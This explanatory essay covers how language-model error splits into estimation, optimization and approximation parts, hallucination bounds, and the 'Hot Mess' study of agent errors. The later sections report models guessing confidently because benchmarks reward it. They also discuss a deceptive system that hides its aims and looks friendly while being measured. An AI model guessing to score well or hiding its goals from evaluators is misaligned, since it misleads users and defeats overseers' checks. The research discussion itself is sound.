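*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* separated estimation error from optimization error by training on repeated text. Up to about four passes over the same text gave almost the same loss as training on the same number of fresh tokens, but after many more passes, further repetition barely lowered the loss. So at those sizes, much of the token term was optimization error, caused by too few training steps. An engineer who mistook it for estimation error would have bought new text when a second pass over the existing text would have worked nearly as well.

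The term also depends on the training recipe. Hoffmann and colleagues gradually lower the learning rate (the size of each step) during training. When they planned that decline for a run more than 25% longer than the actual one, the loss was clearly worse with the same parameters and tokens. Changing the optimizer from Adam to AdamW lowered the loss in the models they tested, again with N and D unchanged. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fitted the formula to diffusion models, a different kind of language model. Its results suggest using 2.2 to 6.7 times as much training data as Chinchilla's rule recommends, with a correspondingly smaller model.

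### The floor depends on the text and the context

The entropy of text, which is the lowest loss a model can reach, depends on the kind of text. Chinchilla's loss was 0.34 bits per byte on a collection of computer code, 0.55 on old books from Project Gutenberg, and 1.03 on chat logs from a software forum. (In English, a byte is usually one character.) Each loss is an upper limit on the entropy of that kind of text, provided the test text wasn't in the training data. Jurassic-1, another company's model, reached 0.86 on the chat logs, so at least 0.17 of Chinchilla's loss there was avoidable.

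The figure for old books is below Shannon's lower limit of 0.6 bits per letter. The model may have memorised some of the books, and Shannon's limit came from one small experiment with a guesser who may not have been ideal. At roughly four characters per token, the constant of 1.69 nats per token is also about 0.6 bits per character, but this agreement means little because the training text included code and web pages.

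The floor also falls when the model sees more context, because context is an informative input like any other. Someone who has read a whole program can predict the next line better than someone who has read only the last page. If every model in a fit has the same context limit, the fitted constant includes the extra loss caused by that limit, and a model with a longer context could reach a loss below that constant.

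Some text is predictable in principle but not in practice. Suppose a document contains a password followed by its cryptographic hash, a string of characters that a fixed calculation produces from the password. The hash adds nothing to the entropy, because the password determines it. But a model that can't do the calculation has to guess each character from 16 options, which adds 2.77 nats of loss per character. Wilson (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, makes a similar point about pseudorandom numbers and chaotic systems, and defines a time-bounded entropy that treats as random anything an observer with limited computing power can't predict. The lowest loss any real model could reach may therefore be well above the Shannon entropy.

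### A sudden fall in 2026

Until recently, companies seldom published the losses of their best models. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did so in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and proposed that developers use loss as a shared measure for safety limits. The test text is a fixed set of code from OpenAI's codebase that the models hadn't trained on. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce major results in mathematics. All three are far below the floor of 1.69 that Hoffmann and colleagues estimated for a different corpus.

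Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses, which fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. At the earlier rate, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years.

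The formula implies the opposite, that the loss should fall more and more slowly with steady growth in computing. If a company always divides its computing budget in the best way, the parameter and token terms both shrink in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), or about C^(−0.18) with the refitted exponents. Each tenfold increase in computing then removes about a third of the remaining avoidable loss.

A loss of 0.76 rules out a floor of around 0.9 on the same text. Someone fitting a curve at the end of 2025 could have inferred such a floor, or concluded that transformers had reached the limit of what they could represent, because the curve seemed to be levelling off. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, despite being almost three years apart. If the measurements are comparable, at least 0.15 of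 GPT-4's loss was avoidable, and the levelling off came from something else.

gw, a forum commenter, suggests a simple cause in *gw's Shortform* (2026). OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, and then applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing power within a few months. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely true, but it fits the dates. If it is right, the curve was flat because the company had barely increased the effective size of its training runs, and it held no information about the floor or the model class. The horizontal axis of OpenAI's chart is time. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against the computing used for training, which is what someone fitting the formula would need.

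It is also unclear how comparable the losses are. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase notes that the chart may not correct for this. Suppose GPT-4 cuts a file into 1,000 tokens with a loss of 0.91 nats per token, for a total of 910 nats. A model that predicts the file equally well but cuts it into 900 tokens has a loss of 1.01 nats per token. This could have hidden real progress. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small. If the test code uses software released after the older models were trained, distribution shift would also cause part of their higher loss.

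On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). That curve also falls over time, so the overall decline is less likely to be peculiar to OpenAI's test set, but the two companies' figures aren't directly comparable.

According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), Pachocki's post lists an unknown floor among the difficulties of using loss as a limit. The value of the floor greatly affects how one interprets the fall from 0.91 to 0.76. The table shows how much more computing the fall would have required for different floors, using the refitted exponents and assuming no change in methods or data.

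| Assumed floor | Avoidable loss at 0.91 | Avoidable loss at 0.76 | Increase in computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.46 | about 5 times |
| 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.16 | about 40 times |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.06 | about 1,100 times |

The exponents come from much smaller models trained on general text, so the figures are only illustrative. The fall in loss needs no special explanation if the floor is 0.3, but with a floor of 0.7 it would have required an enormous improvement in methods, and the loss could hardly fall further. Pachocki expects further gains in ability at losses of 0.68 to 0.70, which would be impossible with a floor at or close to 0.7.

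The lowest loss reached on unseen text is only an upper limit on the irreducible loss, even if the loss curve is flat. To find out whether a model class can improve no further, a company would have to train models of several sizes with the same data and recipe, then vary the data, and measure every model's loss per byte, not per token, on the same text.

Even an exact split of the loss would miss much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Larsen and colleagues add that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z, even though its loss would be infinite on any text containing that letter.

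## Can the wrong answers of language models and agents be split in the same way?

A model with a low pretraining loss can still invent a person's date of birth, because the loss is an average over every word of ordinary text and invented facts affect only a few of them. Researchers have therefore also analysed wrong answers directly. One group traced false statements to causes that resemble the parts of excess risk. Another asked the same model the same questions many times and measured how much of its error changed between attempts.

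### False statements as classification errors

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open language model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining leads to some hallucinations even when every statement in the training text is true.

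Their proof turns the language model into a classifier that judges whether a statement is valid. Suppose there are |V| valid statements and |F| plausible false ones. The language model gives each statement a probability, and its error rate, err, is the total probability of the false ones. The classifier accepts a statement if that probability is above 1/|F|. Its test is a mixture of half true text and half random false statements. If m is its error rate on this test, then

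err ≥ 2m − |V|/|F| − δ

The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the difference between the share of true text and the share of the language model's own output that the classifier accepts.

To see why the bound holds, suppose the classifier accepts 10% of the false statements and rejects 20% of the true text, so m is 15%.

- Each accepted falsehood has a probability above 1/|F|, so the language model produces accepted falsehoods at least 10% of the time.
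- It also produces rejected statements 20% of the time, give or take δ. At most |V|/|F| of that can be valid, because there are only |V| valid statements and each rejected one has a probability of at most 1/|F|. The rest is false.

The language model's error rate is therefore at least 30% minus the two corrections. For birthdays, the first correction is about half a percentage point, because each person has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers (the right date and "I don't know"). The second is small after pretraining, because training would otherwise have already lowered the log loss by scaling the probabilities of all accepted statements up or down.

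The bound doesn't make hallucinations inevitable. A program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it imitates ordinary text poorly, so its δ is large.

### Facts that appear once in the training text

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only guess a person's birthday if it wasn't in the training data. How often this happens depends on how much of the text's subject matter is missing from the training sample. Alan Turing found that this can be estimated by counting the examples that appear exactly once in the sample.

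Suppose you have N examples and draw one more. The order of the draws doesn't matter, so the last one is as likely as any other to differ from all the rest. The chance that it is new therefore equals the expected share of examples that appear only once among all N + 1.

Now suppose that a training set has 100 million statements of birthdays, and that 20 million of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. About 20% of the time, the next such statement would be about somebody new. A calibrated model gives birthdays for unfamiliar people about as often, and is right one time in 365. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with 99% probability,

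err ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of examples that appear once. Here the bound is about 18%, less δ. They also give a calibrated method whose error rate is about 20%, so the estimate is nearly exact. With a million statements and the same s, the bound falls to about 8%, and with 10,000 it is useless because the term with N is about 90 points.

The number of people who appear once only indicates how many others are missing. The model may have memorised the birthdays of those who appear once, so it doesn't necessarily get them wrong.

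Kalai and Vempala proved a similar bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), for a setting without prompts or "I don't know" answers. According to *Innovation* (2026), its error term grows with the size of the corpus, and the bound becomes vacuous once the corpus is large enough relative to the number of possible unseen statements. Removing this dependence requires another assumption about the probabilities.

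### Matching the causes to the parts of the error

Kalai and colleagues list several causes of false statements, most of which have a counterpart in the decomposition:

| Cause | Example | Closest counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary facts | An obscure person's birthday | Estimation error |
| A model class that can't represent the rule | A model that sees only the last two words | Approximation error |
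| A capable class, but a poorly fitted model | Possibly miscounted letters | Estimation or optimization error |
| Unfamiliar prompts | Whether a pound of feathers is lighter than a pound of lead | Distribution shift |
| False statements in the training text | Common misconceptions | Wrong training labels |

The second row has the closest match. Kalai and colleagues define opt(G) as the lowest error rate of any valid-or-invalid classifier that the model class can produce, which is the best-in-class risk. Every statement in their setup is either valid or not, so the Bayes error is zero and opt(G) is also the approximation error. Substituting opt(G) for m in the bound gives a minimum for how much any model in the class hallucinates.

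Their example is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the two before it. It should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model makes the same predictions for both and errs at least half the time if they are equally common. Training it on more text wouldn't help, but using a model that predicts from more of the preceding words would.

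Arbitrary facts such as birthdays are like the earlier example of inputs whose labels a coin toss fixed permanently. A lookup table would get every birthday right, so the Bayes error is zero and the error comes from a limited sample. Only text that gives the missing birthdays will reduce this error, and a second pass over the same text adds none. If users ask about people whose birthdays appear nowhere in the source text, the problem is closer to distribution shift.

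Letter-counting errors are harder to classify. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials when Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The model receives the word as four tokens (D, EEP, SEE and K), which makes single letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and answered correctly. Whether V3's mistake is approximation error depends on whether the model class includes models that write out their steps.

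The match between causes and parts is also loose in other ways. The bound is an inequality, so the causes don't add up to the hallucination rate. Pretraining also minimises log loss rather than hallucinations, and a model that always replied "I don't know" would never state a falsehood but would have a very high log loss. Finally, Kalai and colleagues leave out questions with an uncertain answer, such as one about "phones" from a user who meant landlines, so their analysis has no counterpart to the Bayes error.

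### Tests that reward guessing

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to stop them from stating falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues think hallucinations persist after this training because of how the field scores its models. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". They checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", while WildBench gives partial credit.

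This is a fault in the loss function. Even the best possible model guesses under such a score, so its false answers don't count as excess error, and neither more data nor a richer model class would remove them.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If a model is right with probability q, its expected score from answering is q − (1 − q)t/(1 − t), which is positive only if q is above t. A wrong answer loses nine points at a threshold of 0.9 and three at 0.75 (the paper has two, apparently a slip).

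Some tests already penalise mistakes. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics for the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis. Right and wrong answers count equally in opposite directions, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not get right. These are rates that the firm reported in late 2026:

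| Model | Month | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | November | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | October | 4% |

A model with a low rate doesn't necessarily know much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates at 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and answers 79% of the questions correctly, so it must get about 12% wrong. That is more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right.

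The rate can change a lot with little change in knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra cut OpenAI's rate from 92% to 51%, with only a modest gain in accuracy. That fits the claim that much guessing comes from how developers train models to respond, and less from missing facts. It doesn't show that benchmark scores taught the models to guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that they did because of the incentives the scores create, but they don't compare models trained under different scoring rules.

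### Errors that change between attempts

An agent that repairs software can fail at a task in the same way every time, or succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used the bias-variance split to distinguish these cases. They wanted to know whether very capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by acting incoherently, the "hot mess" of the title.

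The standard split measures variance over training sets. Hägele and colleagues instead keep one trained model fixed and sample at least 30 answers to each question. The answers differ because the model chooses its words partly at random and, on the multiple-choice tests, because the example questions in the prompt also change. They assume that the answer keys contain no noise, so the error consists only of bias and variance. Then they add up over all questions:

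variance share = total variance / total error

They call this error-incoherence. It is 0 when the model gives the same wrong answer every time, and 1 when the model's average answer is right and all its error comes from variation between its answers.

In software repair, a unit test checks one piece of the program's behaviour, and each attempt passes it (1) or fails it (0). If a model passes a test in a fraction p of attempts, its average squared error is 1 − p, the sum of a squared bias of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). The variance's share of the error is therefore p. Over many tests, this share is the chance that a fresh attempt will pass a test that an earlier attempt failed.

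Hägele and colleagues tested models on two multiple-choice benchmarks, GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge), and on SWE-bench, in which agents fix reported problems in real software. They also asked safety questions, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They ran the study in summer 2025, so it doesn't cover the far more capable agents of late 2026.

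The variance share rose with the length of the reasoning, or the number of actions, in every setting. Model size had a less regular effect. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Their errors also became more consistent on the easy questions. On the hardest questions, variance fell more slowly than bias, so the variance share stayed level or rose, though Hägele and colleagues describe this trend as noisy.

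Hägele and colleagues got a clearer result from a toy experiment, in which they trained small networks to imitate an optimizer step by step as it moved towards the minimum of a simple function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so they learned to aim for the minimum sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

### Does longer reasoning make answers less consistent?

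Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain the link between length and variance. One reader called the finding "trivially obvious" because harder tasks cause more mistakes. On SWE-bench, though, more mistakes don't automatically mean a higher variance share, since a test that a model passes in 20% of attempts has a lower share than one it passes in 80%.

To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues divided the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts had a much higher variance share but almost the same accuracy. This is better evidence, but it still doesn't show that length causes the higher share. Short lines of reasoning may lead to only one or two of a question's answers, while longer ones could lead to any of them. The pattern would then come from the question and would appear with any model.

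When Hägele and colleagues raised the limit on how long the models could reason, accuracy improved and the variance share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Cutting reasoning short would therefore probably not make answers more consistent.

### What the variance share says about remedies

High variance over training sets suggests collecting more data. High variance over attempts doesn't, because nothing in the measurement shows what another training set would have produced. Suppose a model knows nothing about a question with four options. It could respond in several ways, which the table scores by the squared error of its probabilities:

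| Response over many attempts | Error | Bias | Variance | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the same wrong option | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Picks an option at random each time | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| Always gives each option a probability of 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0% |

The model lacks the same knowledge in every row, and the remedy is also the same if the cause was too little training text. Yet the variance share is 50% in one row and zero in the others. The last row matters because Hägele and colleagues asked the leading models for probabilities in their main multiple-choice results. A model whose probabilities always accurately reflected its ignorance would be counted as making a purely systematic error.

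The variance share helps an engineer decide whether to combine several attempts. With o4-mini on GPQA, averaging the probabilities from E attempts divided the variance by about E and left the bias unchanged. Voting is less reliable. A majority of five is right 94% of the time if the model is right in 80% of attempts, but only 32% of the time if the model is right in 40% and gives the same wrong answer in the rest. Hägele and colleagues also point out that an agent often can't try again because it can't undo its actions.

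### Accidents or wrong goals?

In the blog post accompanying the paper, Hägele and colleagues say their results are evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of goals nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They conclude that researchers should worry relatively more about badly chosen training goals, which would appear as bias.

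The forum writer RobertM objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that variance's share of the error does not measure how large the error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has a share of almost 1, and it could still be extremely capable. RobertM also thought the paper overstated the effect of model size, since larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments.

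Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, apologised for parts of the blog post and revised it to make clear that the measure concerns only the make-up of the errors. But he defended the paper, replying that developers work hard to reduce the total error and that the open question is what the remaining errors will look like. On size, he pointed out that two of three settings showed a clear link between intelligence and inconsistent errors. These were the toy experiment and a survey in which 11 people ranked animals, people, companies and AI models by intelligence or coherence. The third setting, the only one with real language models, gave mixed results, so RobertM's argument is stronger on this point.

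They also disagreed about deceptive AI. RobertM wrote that the paper's assumptions rule out a system that hides its aims. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such a system would consistently produce an outcome nobody wanted, which the method would record as bias. The method would record this only if the system produced that outcome while being measured. RobertM noted to another commenter that a deceptive system could look friendly during measurement. Researchers could then learn nothing about its aims from its errors on science questions.

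A commenter under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* gave a better reason to think that the measure bears on goals. A capable system with a fixed wrong goal would usually know which action best served that goal and choose it every time, so its failures should be consistent. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence that a system is not of this kind. The same commenter called the paper "extremely weak evidence" that more capable AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming. Another commenter noted that random behaviour is sometimes optimal, as in games that require unpredictability.

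Even if most failures are accidents, that doesn't show what caused them. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests repeating failed tasks with one change at a time. If the agent succeeds when the relevant instruction is repeated just before the decision, it had lost track of that instruction. If it succeeds when prompted to ask for more information, it had failed to look for that information. Failures that survive both changes would point to wrong values. The post predicts that losing track of instructions will explain most of the inconsistency in long tasks, but it reports no results.
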